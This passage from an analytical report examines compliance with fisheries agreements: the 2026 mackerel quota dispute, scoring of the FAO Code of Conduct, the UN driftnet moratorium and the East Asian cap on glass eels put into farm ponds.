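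In November the EU proposed setting the total at the advised catch, but most NEAFC members opposed this, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). A month later the UK, Norway, Iceland and the Faroes chose a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71.5% above the advice.

They took this number from ICES's own list of scenarios. It comes from a rule that reduces the fishing rate in proportion to how far the stock is below the upper threshold. The normal target rate is 0.191, so the rule gives:

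0.191 × (2.74 ÷ 4.12) = 0.127

ICES's headline advice was stricter because the stock was also below the lower threshold. ICES advised the catch that would give the stock an even chance of being back above that threshold in 2027. It estimated the risk of the stock still being below the threshold then at 39% with no fishing, 50% with the advised catch, 57% with the four governments' total of 299,010 tonnes, and 79% if the fleets repeated their expected 2025 catch of 755,143 tonnes. The governments' total was therefore riskier than the advice, but much closer to it than to the previous year's fishing.

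The shares did more damage. The four gave themselves 79.45% of the total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which by itself was 36% above the headline advice. Russia then set its quota at 67,548 tonnes, or 22.5% of the total allowable catch, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). SeafoodSource's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission continues steps to address Russian mackerel fishing* found it unclear which total this meant, because NEAFC had never agreed one. The percentage roughly fits the four governments' total of 299,010 tonnes, of which 67,548 is 22.6%. Together, the four and Russia claimed 102% of that total, not counting any quotas for the EU and Greenland.

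The table below compares those claims with each party's catch in 2023, calculated from ICES records. The EU's 2026 figure is its usual share, and the figures for the other four are their shares after they transferred quota among themselves.

| Party | 2023 catch as share of ICES advice | 2026 claim as share of 299,010 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 27.7% | 30.55% |
| Norway | 27.3% | 26.40% |
| Faroe Islands | 22.5% | 12.00% |
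| Iceland | 18.1% | 10.50% |
| EU | 21.3% | 21.85% |
| Russia | 14.3% | 22.6% |
| Greenland | 3.6% | not included |
| Total | 134.7% | 123.9% |

Excluding Greenland, the 2026 claims total about 370,400 tonnes, more than twice the headline advice. The Commission warned that total pressure on the stock could exceed 400,000 tonnes, according to Ocean and Coastal Futures.

### What each side says about shares

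The EU's case is based on its historic share and its own restraint. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which represents fishing interests before the Commission, put the EU's share at 21.85% and called for respect for historic sharing arrangements. In a February letter, *Northeast Atlantic Mackerel* (2026), the council argued that the EU had complied and was now bearing the consequences of other states' overfishing. The four-party deal left 20.55% for everyone else, which is less than the EU's usual share alone. World Fishing reported a similar complaint from Europêche, the EU industry's association. Fish Focus reported further objections that the deal excluded Greenland and did nothing to limit Russia.

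The European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) describes the EU as the only party that has kept its share stable. Catch records support this for 2023, when the EU's fleets landed 21.3% of the advised total, but less well for 2018, when the countries that now make up the EU landed about 212,000 tonnes, or 38% of the advised total.

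The four governments presented their deal as a stopgap. In the Agreed Record, they regretted that the six coastal states had not reached a full agreement and said they were willing to keep negotiating. They also wanted a report on where the stock is found to be updated every year as evidence for deciding shares. Using this evidence favours countries whose waters the fish have moved into. Norway's fisheries minister, Marianne Sivertsen Næss, said the deal would help to limit fishing.

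In 2023, the UK, Norway, the Faroes and Iceland together caught 95.5% of the advised total. IceNews' *Agreement reached for Northeast Atlantic mackerel quotas between Norway, Faroe Islands, UK* (2024) describes the deal that the first three made the following year. By 2026 the four were claiming 79.45%, and the Faroes and Iceland had given up the most. But the four had also asked ICES to test the effects of catches 10, 20 or 30% above its advice every year, so they evidently thought continued overfishing was possible.

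Russia blames the lack of a full agreement. Its chief delegate to NEAFC, Kirill Kolonchin, said that rival claims by fishing states were causing constant overfishing, and he accused one party of using the commission's recommendations to apply political pressure (Fishnews' *НЕАФК обсудит стратегии на 2027 год*). European statements describe Russia's quota as nearly five times its 2004 level. But ICES recorded a Russian catch of 49,489 tonnes in 2004 and 84,526 in 2024, so the 2026 quota was about a third above the 2004 catch and a fifth below the 2024 catch. Russia's share jumped mainly because the others cut their quotas far more.

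### How the EU gave up the lower total

The EU began 2026 with provisional quotas based on a total of 156,921 tonnes, 90% of the headline advice. Its fleets therefore faced much deeper cuts than their competitors. In its February letter, the Pelagic Advisory Council called it "untenable" for the EU to adopt a lower total and reduce its share as a negotiating strategy, because the other parties would benefit at the EU industry's expense. The EU was in the position of Riddell's State A, whose restraint leaves more fish for State B.

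Talks on 5 and 6 March failed. On 30 March, EU ministers replaced the 70% cut with one of 48%, the same reduction the four governments had chosen. Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* attributes the change to the lack of an agreement with other countries on a deeper cut. With the EU's share at 21.85%, the change added about 27,000 tonnes to its fleets' quota. RTÉ's *€32m mackerel agreement secured at EU council* (2026) reports that Ireland's 2026 quota became about 18,800 tonnes, down from 39,000 in 2025. One Irish skipper said his boat had fished for 14 days and would have been tied up until 2027 without the extra quota.

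The EU had kept to the scientific advice for three months. It returned to the higher total legally and publicly, after the other governments had refused to match its restraint.

### Lost certificates and closed ports

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit organisation, certifies fisheries so that their products can carry its eco-label. Mackerel lost its certification in 2019, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North East Atlantic*. Herring and blue whiting fisheries in the region later lost theirs too. Fishnews reported that, by the MSC's count, the catch from the three stocks exceeded the advised amount by about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade.

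Losing the label did not stop the overfishing. Declared mackerel quotas rose from 864,000 tonnes in 2019 to nearly 1.19 million in 2022, and catches rose from 9% to 32% above the advised level. Quotas might have been even higher if the label had never been at stake. But every mackerel fishery in the region lost its certificate, which weakened the penalty because a country that restrained its fleet would not get the label back while the others overfished.

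The North Atlantic Pelagic Advocacy Group, which represents 58 companies that buy or sell these fish, has called on all seven parties to agree on shares. *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reports that European supermarkets warned the industry in October 2026 that mackerel and herring needed a lasting solution. A supermarket can refuse mackerel from some parties and keep buying it from others. The EU could also use a 2012 regulation that allows trade measures against countries that permit unsustainable fishing, and the Pelagic Advisory Council asked the Commission about using it.

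In June 2026, every NEAFC member except Russia agreed to an EU proposal to cap Russian mackerel catches in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. That is 0.5% of the four governments' total and about 2% of the quota Russia had set for itself. ICES notes that around 90% of Russia's catch used to come from the international waters NEAFC regulates, so the cap covered most of its fishing.

Russia objected, so the cap did not bind it. But vessels from members that had accepted the measure could not refuel Russian boats carrying mackerel above the cap or take fish from them at sea. The EU, the UK and Iceland also closed their ports to vessels carrying Russian mackerel above the cap. The EU applied the rules from 3 July and turned some vessels away that summer. The measures took effect across NEAFC on 28 August.

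The Commission then asked its partners to extend these restrictions to their own waters and to ban all transfers of fish at sea. Norway and the Faroes had supported the cap but were not among the governments reported to have closed their ports. The Faroes had also transferred 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota to Russia, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*, and the Faroese government agreed to continue its yearly fisheries talks with Moscow. The five governments acted together against Russia, which was outside their deals, while some of them still had fish to trade with it.

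### An agreed total for 2027

ICES doubled its catch advice for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes because the spawning stock had risen above the "precautionary limit" (Jonassen 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*), presumably the lower threshold. A stock above that threshold no longer needs the stricter rule that ICES used for 2026, so part of the increase probably came from the change of rule and not from extra fish. The 2025 stock needed to grow by only 12% to cross the threshold, but the advice rose by 102%.

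NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) described the same advice as a cut of 11%. If it was comparing the advice with the expected catch in 2026, the fleets were on course to land about 397,000 tonnes that year. That would be 127% above the 2026 advice, a larger excess than in 2018 and the worst since 2010, even though the fleets would have cut their catch by 47% from the level expected for 2025.

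The EU, Norway, the Faroes, Greenland, Iceland and the UK met in London from 20 to 22 October 2026 and accepted the advised total catch. They could not agree on how to share it but said they would resume those talks as soon as possible. They also called for stricter checks at sea and in ports, which would help against hidden catches but would not reduce the quotas governments had announced.

In November NEAFC adopted the same total by majority vote, with Russia voting against (Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*). Russia received 1,765 tonnes, again 0.5% of the total, with penalties for exceeding it. That autumn the parties had also accepted ICES's advice for herring and blue whiting but had not agreed how to divide the totals. They noted that when one government set a national quota, this did not mean the others accepted its size (Fishnews' *Лимиты путассу и сельди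 в Атлантике пока не поделили*).

The four governments' shares are due to apply through 2028. If they keep to 79.45% and the EU keeps its 21.85%, these five parties will claim 101.3% of whatever total the scientists advise. For 2027 that comes to about 357,500 tonnes, not counting Greenland or Russia. If Russia also repeats its 2026 quota, the sum reaches about 425,000 tonnes, 20% above the scientists' advice.

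Leaving Greenland aside, the UK, Norway, the Faroes, Iceland, the EU and Russia could have kept within 299,010 tonnes in 2026 if each had cut its claim by about a fifth. But a government that accepts a smaller share for one season risks having that figure used against it in talks on a permanent division. It can avoid that risk by accepting the scientific total and setting its quota at the share it has always claimed.

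## The FAO Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries: a voluntary code scored in 53 countries

Compliance with the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries is harder to judge than compliance with a southern bluefin or mackerel quota, which anyone with reliable catch figures can check. FAO's members adopted the Code unanimously in October 1995 as a voluntary guide to managing any fishery in the world. It contains no quotas, and a government follows it mainly by passing laws, collecting data, limiting the size of its fleet and paying for inspections.

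### What governments agreed to

The code's practical articles cover fisheries management, fishing operations, fish farming, coastal planning, trade and research. Caddy (2007), in *Using questionnaires based on the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries*, notes that many of the code's statements begin with "States should".

Article 7, on fisheries management, is the core of the code. It calls on governments to set two benchmarks for each stock. A target reference point is the stock size or fishing rate that managers aim for. A limit reference point is the level at which they must act quickly, for example by closing the fishery. The lower of the two ICES thresholds for mackerel is a limit reference point. The article also calls on governments to shrink fleets that are too large for their stocks, reduce the catch of unwanted species and control illegal fishing.

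FAO has added more detailed documents, all of them voluntary. Its Committee on Fisheries, where governments meet every two years, adopted international plans of action on seabirds, sharks and fleet size in 1999 and on illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing in 2001. FAO's staff also write technical guidelines, and there were 15 by June 2007.

*Analysis of the implementation and impact of the FAO Code of Conduct* (Hosch, 2009) traces the code to a 1991 meeting of the same committee, when fishing was growing faster than stocks could sustain. Governments were already negotiating two treaties on high-seas fishing, and FAO's governing bodies wanted a voluntary text that was consistent with the treaties but covered all fisheries.

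Its voluntary form gave the code a much wider reach than binding fisheries treaties. By early 2007 only 65 states had ratified the UN Fish Stocks Agreement and 35 the FAO treaty on high-seas vessels, according to Friedrich's *Legal Challenges of Nonbinding Instruments*. China, Indonesia, Peru and Thailand were among the large fishing nations that had not joined the Fish Stocks Agreement. The code is addressed to all of them, as well as to fishing companies, crews and Taiwan, which is not an FAO member. But it leaves the hardest decisions, on quotas and enforcement, to governments and regional commissions.

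### How governments report on themselves

FAO monitors the code by sending governments a questionnaire every two years and summarising the answers for the Committee on Fisheries. Governments assess their own progress, without verification. Friedrich found that FAO presented the answers in a way that kept outsiders from linking them to particular states, so no government could be embarrassed by its answers. He thought the exercise still helped to identify common problems and keep the code on national agendas.

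Sixty-nine countries replied in 1999, 105 in 2003, 49 in 2005 and 70 in 2007. FAO's *Progress in the implementation of the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries* (2022) reports that 118 members and the EU replied in 2020, but only 98 and the EU, or half the membership, did so in 2022. These counts understate coverage in Europe because the EU answers most questions on behalf of its member countries (FAO, 2012). Elsewhere, countries that don't reply may be performing poorly, since a government with little progress to report has less reason to reply.

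The independent assessors who later scored compliance with the code suspected that some governments wrote at length in their replies about research, trade and fish farming to draw attention away from failures under Article 7.

### Scoring 53 countries

*Safe Conduct?* (Pitcher, Kalikoski and colleagues, 2008) assessed 53 countries that landed about 96% of the world's marine catch. The assessors were three university researchers and a manager at the conservation organisation WWF, which helped fund the work. They published a shorter account in *Nature* in February 2009.

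The study condensed the 46 clauses of Article 7 into 44 questions and scored each country from 0 to 10 on every question, using information for 2003 to 2005. The evidence came from laws, official reports, published research and contacts in each country. Outside experts checked most of the country reports, which stayed open to correction.

On reference points, for example, a country that had applied a simple stock model to one or two fisheries would normally score no more than 3. If it had done the same for most of its fisheries, it could score 6. Canada scored 9 because it had assessed most of its fisheries with the latest methods.

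The assessors also recorded how uncertain they were about each score. They combined the scores using a statistical method that places countries with similar results close together, and repeated the calculation with each score varied within its range of uncertainty. This gave each country an overall percentage with a margin of error. They called 70% or more "good", about 60% "passable" and less than 40% a "fail".

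No country reached 70%. Only Norway, the United States, Canada, Australia, Iceland and Namibia had margins of error that included 60%. Another 28 countries failed, including Peru, India, Russia, Indonesia and Thailand. These 28 took more than 40% of the world's marine catch, according to Common Dreams (2009). The 2008 report attributes more than two-thirds of the catch to countries that "fail to comply", presumably a wider group. The pass marks are arbitrary, but the assessors argued that moving them slightly would not change the overall results.

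The scoring also separated a country's "intentions" (its objectives, procedures and precautionary rules) from its "implementation" (how it managed its fleets, treated fishing communities and enforced its rules).

| | Intentions | Implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 25 | 19 |
| Countries whose margin reached "good" | 1 | 0 |
| Countries rated "passable" | 7 | 2 |
| Countries that failed | 19 | 28 |

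Implementation scores were 8 percentage points lower on average. The gap was consistent but small compared with how far most countries fell short of a good score. Weak enforcement was therefore only part of the problem. Many governments had also not adopted adequate rules and plans.

The gap was larger for fleet size. Countries scored 1.7 points out of 10 higher for measuring their fleets and planning to shrink them than for shrinking them. Only the United States, New Zealand, Iceland and Japan had clearly good scores for reducing excess capacity, while 48 countries failed or came close to failing. Myanmar was an exception because its fleet seems to have shrunk through neglect. Its score for action rose without any effort to follow the code, so it complied without the code being effective.

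Countries did best on flags of convenience, the practice of registering a vessel in a country with lax rules. Forty of the 53 scored at or near 7 out of 10. Illegal fishing was among the lowest-scoring issues, with an average of 3.4.

The southern bluefin case is a reason to doubt even some of the better scores. Pitcher and colleagues listed Japan among the 14 countries with acceptable scores for controlling illegal fishing in 2003 to 2005, but Japan later acknowledged a substantial unreported catch for 2005. One fishery isn't enough to judge a whole country's score, but a review based largely on documents and expert opinion can miss catches that nobody recorded.

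A high score is also weak evidence of how a country behaves when it has to share a stock. Norway and Iceland both scored in the top six, but their mackerel quotas later helped push the total catch far above the scientific advice.

### Wealth, government and neighbours

Developed countries averaged 4.6 out of 10 and developing countries 2.6. The ranges overlapped widely, from 2.9 to 6.0 for developed countries and from 0.9 to 5.6 for developing ones. Namibia and Malaysia scored much higher than expected for their income, while EU countries scored lower.

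The Chayeses' "managerial" view, which explains non-compliance mainly by a lack of means, fits the poorer countries reasonably well but the richer ones badly. Legal Planet's *Irresponsible fisheries* (2009), in its account of the *Nature* article, similarly said that targeted aid could help poor countries that want to comply, but that compliance was disappointing even among wealthy countries.

The scores correlated more closely with quality of government than with development. The correlation was 0.86 with the World Bank's governance indicators and 0.84 with Transparency International's corruption index, against 0.69 with the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. A correlation of 0.86 means governance could statistically account for about three-quarters of the variation in scores. The assessment may therefore have measured how well countries are governed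 in general rather than how seriously they took the code. Experts may also have given countries with good reputations the benefit of the doubt.

Borsky and Raschky (2012), in *A Spatial Econometric Analysis of Compliance with an International Environmental Agreement*, reanalysed the scores for 49 of the countries. Once they controlled for quality of government, income per person had no clear effect. A one-standard-deviation improvement in governance was associated with a score about 1.2 points higher, out of 10, for managing stocks, fleets and gear. EU membership was associated with a score about 1.1 points lower.

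The study's main question was whether a country complies more when others do. For each country, it averaged the scores of all the others, giving much more weight to those nearby. Neighbours can influence each other at the same time, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. The study therefore predicted the neighbours' scores from characteristics such as their quality of government, and used these predictions in place of the actual scores.

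When the weighted average of the other countries' scores was one point higher, a country's own score was about 0.65 points higher for managing stocks, fleets and gear, and 0.78 points higher for monitoring and enforcement. Scores for the treatment of fishing communities showed no such effect. Borsky and Raschky concluded that governments watch one another and fear sanctions, particularly over measures that cost money.

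The evidence for that explanation is weak. The data include nothing on sanctions, and neighbouring countries often share fish stocks, regional commissions and advisers, which could raise or lower their scores together. The statistical model accounts for some shared influences, but it cannot rule them all out with scores from a single period.

The contrast between costly measures and mere plans also depends on how countries are weighted. When Borsky and Raschky gave more weight to countries that belonged to the same environmental agreements, the effect appeared in two of the three implementation categories and two of the three intention categories. They also estimated that the richest quarter of countries influenced others more than the poorest quarter did, by 3.9 to 1.8. The standard error for the richest quarter was 15.2, so the estimates can't support that claim. They themselves concluded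 from the low overall scores that pressure between governments was not enough to protect the stocks.

### Why FAO's review was more favourable

Hosch, a consultant to FAO, reviewed the code's first 13 years for the Committee on Fisheries in 2009. He found few fundamental changes in fishing itself and slow progress in practice in many areas, though fish farming had improved considerably. He was more positive about laws, policies and institutions, which the code had shaped around the world. Governments had also quickly taken up the plan of action on illegal fishing.

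Hosch described change since 1995, whereas Pitcher and colleagues measured how far each country still was from the code's standard. A country that rose from 10% to 35% in a decade would have made real progress but would still have a failing score. A government can also adopt a national plan against illegal fishing, as FAO's members agreed to do in 2001, and still score badly because illegal fishing continues.

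The two accounts are also closer than their conclusions suggest. Hosch and two colleagues later examined nine cases. According to Borsky and Raschky's summary, they found that many countries had written the code's aims into law but that fishing practices had hardly changed, which they blamed on administrative inertia and a lack of political will.

Neither review can show what the code caused. Pitcher and colleagues had no scores from before 1995, so Norway might have reached about 60% without the code. There was also no comparison group of countries outside the code, because it applies to every state, including those that do not belong to FAO. Hosch thought it unreasonable to quantify the changes or attribute them mainly to the code, although he credited it with noticeable progress against illegal fishing.

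Comparing countries that FAO helped with similar ones it did not help would be more informative. Friedrich lists Namibia, Malaysia, Angola and Vietnam among the countries whose fisheries laws FAO had recently helped to revise. Namibia was in the top six and Malaysia in the middle, but Angola and Vietnam were near the bottom. These rankings prove little either way, since some of the help may have come after the scoring period and governments that ask for help may differ from those that don't.

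In *Sustainability implications of honouring the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries*, Coll and colleagues (2013) compared the scores with ecological indicators and reported that fishing was more sustainable where compliance was higher. This is encouraging, but well-governed countries might have had both better scores and healthier fisheries without the code.

### From code to treaty

Pitcher and colleagues recommended turning Article 7 into a binding treaty. Governments have instead made parts of the code binding, one at a time. Some of its principles were already law for states that had joined the treaties it drew on. Others have entered national law. FAO has told the United Nations that it considers the code and the plans of action when it helps draft or revise fisheries legislation.

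The clearest case is the Port State Measures Agreement. The 2001 plan of action on illegal fishing asked governments to check foreign fishing vessels in their ports, and in 2005 FAO's members endorsed a voluntary model for doing so. They approved the Agreement, a binding treaty, in 2009, and it took effect in June 2016. A foreign vessel must ask permission before entering port. If there is sufficient proof that it has fished illegally, the port state must keep it out or let it in only for inspection and enforcement, and must not let it land its catch or refuel.

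These duties were probably easier to accept than a duty to shrink one's own fleet, because they mostly burden foreign vessels. They also give the job of checking a vessel to a government other than the one that licensed it. But the treaty does not cover vessels landing fish in their own country, so it would not have exposed Japanese boats that brought unreported southern bluefin home. FAO's members celebrated the treaty's tenth anniversary in 2026, according to Maritimafrica's *FAO Members celebrate 10th anniversary of landmark fisheries treaty*.

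Another treaty, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, overlaps with the code but did not grow directly out of it. The agreement prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing and restricts them for overfished stocks. It has been in force since 15 September 2025, according to World Trade Scanner's *WTO Fisheries Subsidy Panel Holds First Meet*. Governments postponed negotiating general limits on subsidies that enlarge fleets. Action on excess capacity, on which 48 of the 53 countries had scored at or near a fail, therefore remains largely voluntary.

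The rest of the code still depends on self-reporting. FAO's *Statistical analysis of Members' responses to the questionnaire* (2025) covers the code's article on trade and on what happens to fish after capture. It lists the members that replied, but its tables make it easier to see regional or overall distributions of answers than any one government's record. For the September 2026 session of the Committee on Fisheries, FAO's *Working documents* list one paper covering the state of the world's fisheries, progress in implementing the code and the UN's sustainable development indicators for the oceans.

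## Driftnets and Japanese eel: voluntary limits under outside pressure

Governments that scored badly on the FAO code faced no penalty, but two other voluntary limits came with a threat of trade restrictions. Fleets using giant driftnets on the high seas risked American trade sanctions if they ignored a UN call to stop, and eel farmers in East Asia risked international controls on the eel trade. Most of the driftnet fleets stopped, while the eel farmers' governments agreed on a cap so high that farmers seldom had to change what they did.

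### The call to stop driftnetting

A driftnet is a long net that hangs vertically from floats and moves with the current. Crews use it to catch squid, tuna or salmon, but it also entangles dolphins, turtles, seabirds and sharks. The UN General Assembly's *Resolution 44/225* (1989) noted that such nets could be 48 kilometres or more in total length.

The Assembly adopted that resolution by consensus on 22 December 1989. It did not bind states. As FAO described it, driftnetting should stop if governments had not met certain conditions by 30 June 1992. Fishing nations could therefore argue that they had met the conditions and keep driftnetting.

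Japan was still defending this compromise two years later. Its UN ambassador, Hatano (1991), in *Letter dated 14 November 1991 from the Permanent Representative of Japan*, circulated a paper warning that the 1989 consensus was under threat. Five weeks later the UN General Assembly adopted a stricter text without a vote, *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing and its impact on the living marine resources* (1991), usually cited as resolution 46/215. It called on members to shrink the areas where driftnet fleets worked, beginning on 1 January 1992, and to halt all large-scale driftnetting on the high seas by the end of that year.

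By then the main fishing nations had largely decided to stop using large driftnets. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed during 1991 to stop using nets 30 to 40 miles long in the Pacific, according to Salem Press' *Great Events from History*, an encyclopedia. The UN General Assembly, in the preamble to its 1991 resolution, also welcomed the end of large-scale driftnetting in the South Pacific ahead of the deadline set in 1989.

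### What American sanctions added

In 1992 the US Congress passed the High Seas Driftnet Fisheries Enforcement Act, which attached penalties in American law to a non-binding UN resolution. It allowed the Commerce Department to close American ports to countries that violated the UN moratorium and to impose sanctions on them, with import bans as the main threat. The deadline for the moratorium was the last day of 1992, so no fleet could have missed it when the Act passed, although Salem Press presents the Act as a response to countries that were ignoring the ban.

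The first documented violation came in May 1993, when the US Coast Guard boarded two Chinese vessels using driftnets 800 miles south of Alaska and ordered them home. EBSCO, another reference work, says that most countries were honouring the ban a year after the resolution, although some still allowed nets many miles long. Very long nets almost disappeared from the North Pacific, and driftnetting essentially ceased in the South Pacific. These descriptions show a steep fall, but without vessel counts we can't tell how large it was.

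Some driftnetting continued. The UN General Assembly's *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing; unauthorized fishing in zones of national jurisdiction* (1996) still urged compliance with the moratorium. *Annual Driftnet Reports to Congress*, a page from the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, refers to the "continued widespread use" of large driftnets on the high seas. That is consistent with a near-disappearance in the North Pacific if the remaining nets are in other seas, but the phrase may also be out of date. The agency used to report to Congress on foreign driftnetting every year, and Congress has since moved the subject into a report on international fisheries that appears every two years.

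The United States has also widened the patrols that began as Operation Driftnet, which now target every kind of illegal fishing in the North Pacific, according to National Fisherman's *Shark finning endangered species found in high seas boardings*. This suggests that the patrols no longer find enough driftnets to keep them busy, though governments also widen patrols for other reasons.

The 1992 Act came after the three Asian governments had agreed to stop and after the South Pacific fishery had closed, which limits how much of the stop it can explain. Those governments may, however, have anticipated the Act or responded to earlier American pressure. The Act better explains why the fleets did not return, since a government that let its boats resume would have risked its seafood exports. The resolution set a single date and a rule that no government had voted against. Without it, the United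 States would have been punishing foreign fleets for breaking an American rule. Because the two measures came within a year of each other, comparing catches before and after cannot separate their effects.

### An informal cap on young eels

Japanese eels spawn near the Mariana Islands, and their young drift to the coasts of East Asia. Fishers catch them there as transparent "glass eels" weighing about 0.2 grams, and farmers raise them in ponds. No one can yet breed eels at commercial scale, so every farmed eel was born in the wild. Limiting how many glass eels go into ponds is therefore an indirect way to limit the catch.

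In June 2014 the International Union for Conservation of Nature put the Japanese eel on its Red List of threatened species. Three months later, officials from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to cut the amount of young eels going into farm ponds by 20%, according to Kyodo News' *Four Asian nations agree to 20 percent cut in Japanese glass eel* (2014). Their joint statement measured the cut from what each side's farmers had used in the 2013–14 season. The four had been meeting since 2012 without adopting any limit, and Hagiwara's *Enhanced De Facto Constraints Imposed by Non-legally Binding Instruments* (2023) credits the Red List entry with speeding up the talks.

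The agreement's form suited Taiwan, which the other three members do not recognise as a state. With a treaty, they would have had to settle in what capacity Taiwan was signing. The statement is instead between fisheries bodies, including the "Fisheries Agency of Chinese Taipei", and later releases describe all four members as "economies" in the Asia-Pacific trade forum APEC. Japan's Fisheries Agency told Hagiwara that the texts create no legal rights or duties between the participants. It regards them as joint commitments that each side carries out on its own responsibility.

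Japan carried out its commitment by law. Parliament had passed the Inland Water Fishery Promotion Act in June 2014, almost three months before the joint statement, and from June 2015 the government used it to license eel farms. Each farmer has a quota within the national limit of 21.7 tonnes and reports to the Fisheries Agency every month. A farmer who exceeds the quota risks up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 2 million yen.

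The other members' rules are weaker. Taiwan also sets individual limits, with fines of NT$30,000 to NT$150,000 for exceeding them. In South Korea a farmers' cooperative polices the limit, and there is no penalty for going over it. In the members' 2026 summary of their rules, China says only that it will consider an input limit further.

According to Hagiwara, China stayed away from the meetings from 2015 until 2022. However, a joint release filed during that period with CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lists China's fisheries bureau as a participant, so China may not have missed every meeting. China's share was 36 of the 78.8 tonnes that the four sides could use in total, and the other three could not make it attend. In 2021, those three promised to make every effort to persuade China to return.

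### Caps and actual input

The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Joint Press Release* (2026) gives each side's figures for Japanese eels put into ponds, shown here in tonnes. The caps began with the 2014–15 season.

| Season | China (cap 36.0) | Japan (cap 21.7) | South Korea (cap 11.1) | Taiwan (cap 10.0) | Total (cap 78.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 29.7 |
| 2012–13 | 7.0 | 12.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 24.1 |
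| 2013–14 | 45.0 | 27.1 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 98.5 |
| 2014–15 | 9.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 | 37.1 |
| 2015–16 | 8.2 | 19.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 40.9 |
| 2016–17 | 16.5 | 19.6 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 54.0 |
| 2017–18 | 3.5 | 14.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 23.9 |
| 2018–19 | 3.0 | 15.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 21.5 |
| 2019–20 | 36.0 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 73.8 |
| 2020–21 | 33.0 | 18.3 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 64.0 |
| 2021–22 | 18.0 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 43.2 |
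| 2022–23 | 20.0 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 0.8 | 47.2 |
| 2023–24 | 9.0 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 34.0 |
| 2024–25 | no figure | 18.7 | 19.2 | 5.1 | 43.0 without China |
| 2025–26 (provisional) | no figure | 14.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 26.6 without China |

The "recent levels" in the 2014 announcement were those of a single exceptional season, 2013–14. Farmers stocked 98.5 tonnes that season, more than three times as much as in either of the two seasons before. A 20% cut from that peak set the cap at nearly three times the average of those two seasons.

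For the next ten seasons, no side reported exceeding its cap. Total input averaged 44 tonnes, or 56% of the limit, mainly because glass eels were scarce. Keeping the commitment therefore required almost no restraint. The most likely exception was 2019–20, when glass eels were plentiful and the total reached 94% of the limit. In April 2020 Japan's Fisheries Agency told prefectures to halt the catch because farmers were close to the national limit, and Japan finished the season at 20.1 tonnes. China reported exactly 36 tonnes, its full allowance, in a year when it was reportedly not attending the meetings.

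These figures come largely from the farmers themselves. China's and Taiwan's are based on information from farming associations, and South Korea's come partly from the cooperative that polices the limit. Some of China's figures are inconsistent. For 2022–23, it reported catching 13.1 tonnes, but also putting 20 tonnes of domestically caught eels into ponds and exporting another 13.3 tonnes. The catch figure covers a calendar year and comes from a different source, which may explain part of the gap.

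WWF Japan's *Current Situation of Eel Stock Management and Trade* (2025) estimates that unreported catches supplied between 10% and 52% of the glass eels Japanese farmers used in each season of the past decade. Most imports came from Hong Kong, which has no glass eel fishery, and WWF Japan suspects that smugglers took them there from Taiwan and mainland China. Poached eels can still count towards an input cap if the farmers who buy them report them.

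Farmers also turned to other species. China's reported use of American eels rose from 9 tonnes in 2011–12 to 33 tonnes in 2019–20. The four sides had promised to take every possible measure not to increase their use of other eels, but customs records show more young eels entering East Asia than the four report using. Demand for American eels has reached Haiti, and Hong Kong imported about 100 tonnes of live young eels from there in 2022.

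### The first clear breach

Glass eels were abundant again in 2024–25, and South Korean farmers stocked 19.2 tonnes, 73% above their cap. Japan and Taiwan, which penalise farmers for exceeding their quotas, stayed within their caps. With only three sets of figures, this is at best weak evidence that penalties help keep farmers within the limits.

A trade newspaper cited by WWF Japan first put the regional total at more than 150 tonnes and later revised it to 132.2 tonnes, still 68% above the joint cap. If the revised estimate and the other three sides' official figures are accurate, Chinese farmers used about 89 tonnes, roughly two and a half times their allowance. As of the 2026 tables, China had still not submitted its figure for that season.

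The members had no agreed response to an excess. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Joint Press Release on the Eighteenth Meeting of the Informal Consultation* (2025), an unnamed member said it would release its excess eels into the wild. Only South Korea's published figures show an excess. Its 8.1 tonnes equal about 41 million glass eels at 0.2 grams each, but its 2026 programme schedules the release of 1.9 million eels. Unless South Korea released many more by other means, nearly all of the excess stayed in the ponds.

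In June 2026 Japan proposed that a member over its limit should release eels or deduct the excess from its allowance, either the next season or over several seasons. Southern bluefin members already accept similar deductions. The eel members agreed only that a member exceeding its limit should report it quickly, explain the cause and state what it would do. They left the remedies for later meetings.

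### The threat of a trade listing

A government that fears a strict rule has a reason to adopt a softer one first, so it can argue that the strict rule is unnecessary. This motive can explain why a commitment exists and why its members want to be seen keeping it. But the commitment only needs to be demanding enough to persuade whoever decides on the stricter rule, and the motive weakens once that rule is defeated.

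For the eel, the stricter rule was a listing in Appendix II of CITES. A listing permits trade, but the exporting country must first certify that the eels were legally caught and that the trade does not threaten the species. The European eel was already listed, and in 2025 the EU proposed adding all the others, partly because customs officers cannot easily tell the species apart. The four East Asian members responded in their June release that a listing might undermine their own management of the eel.

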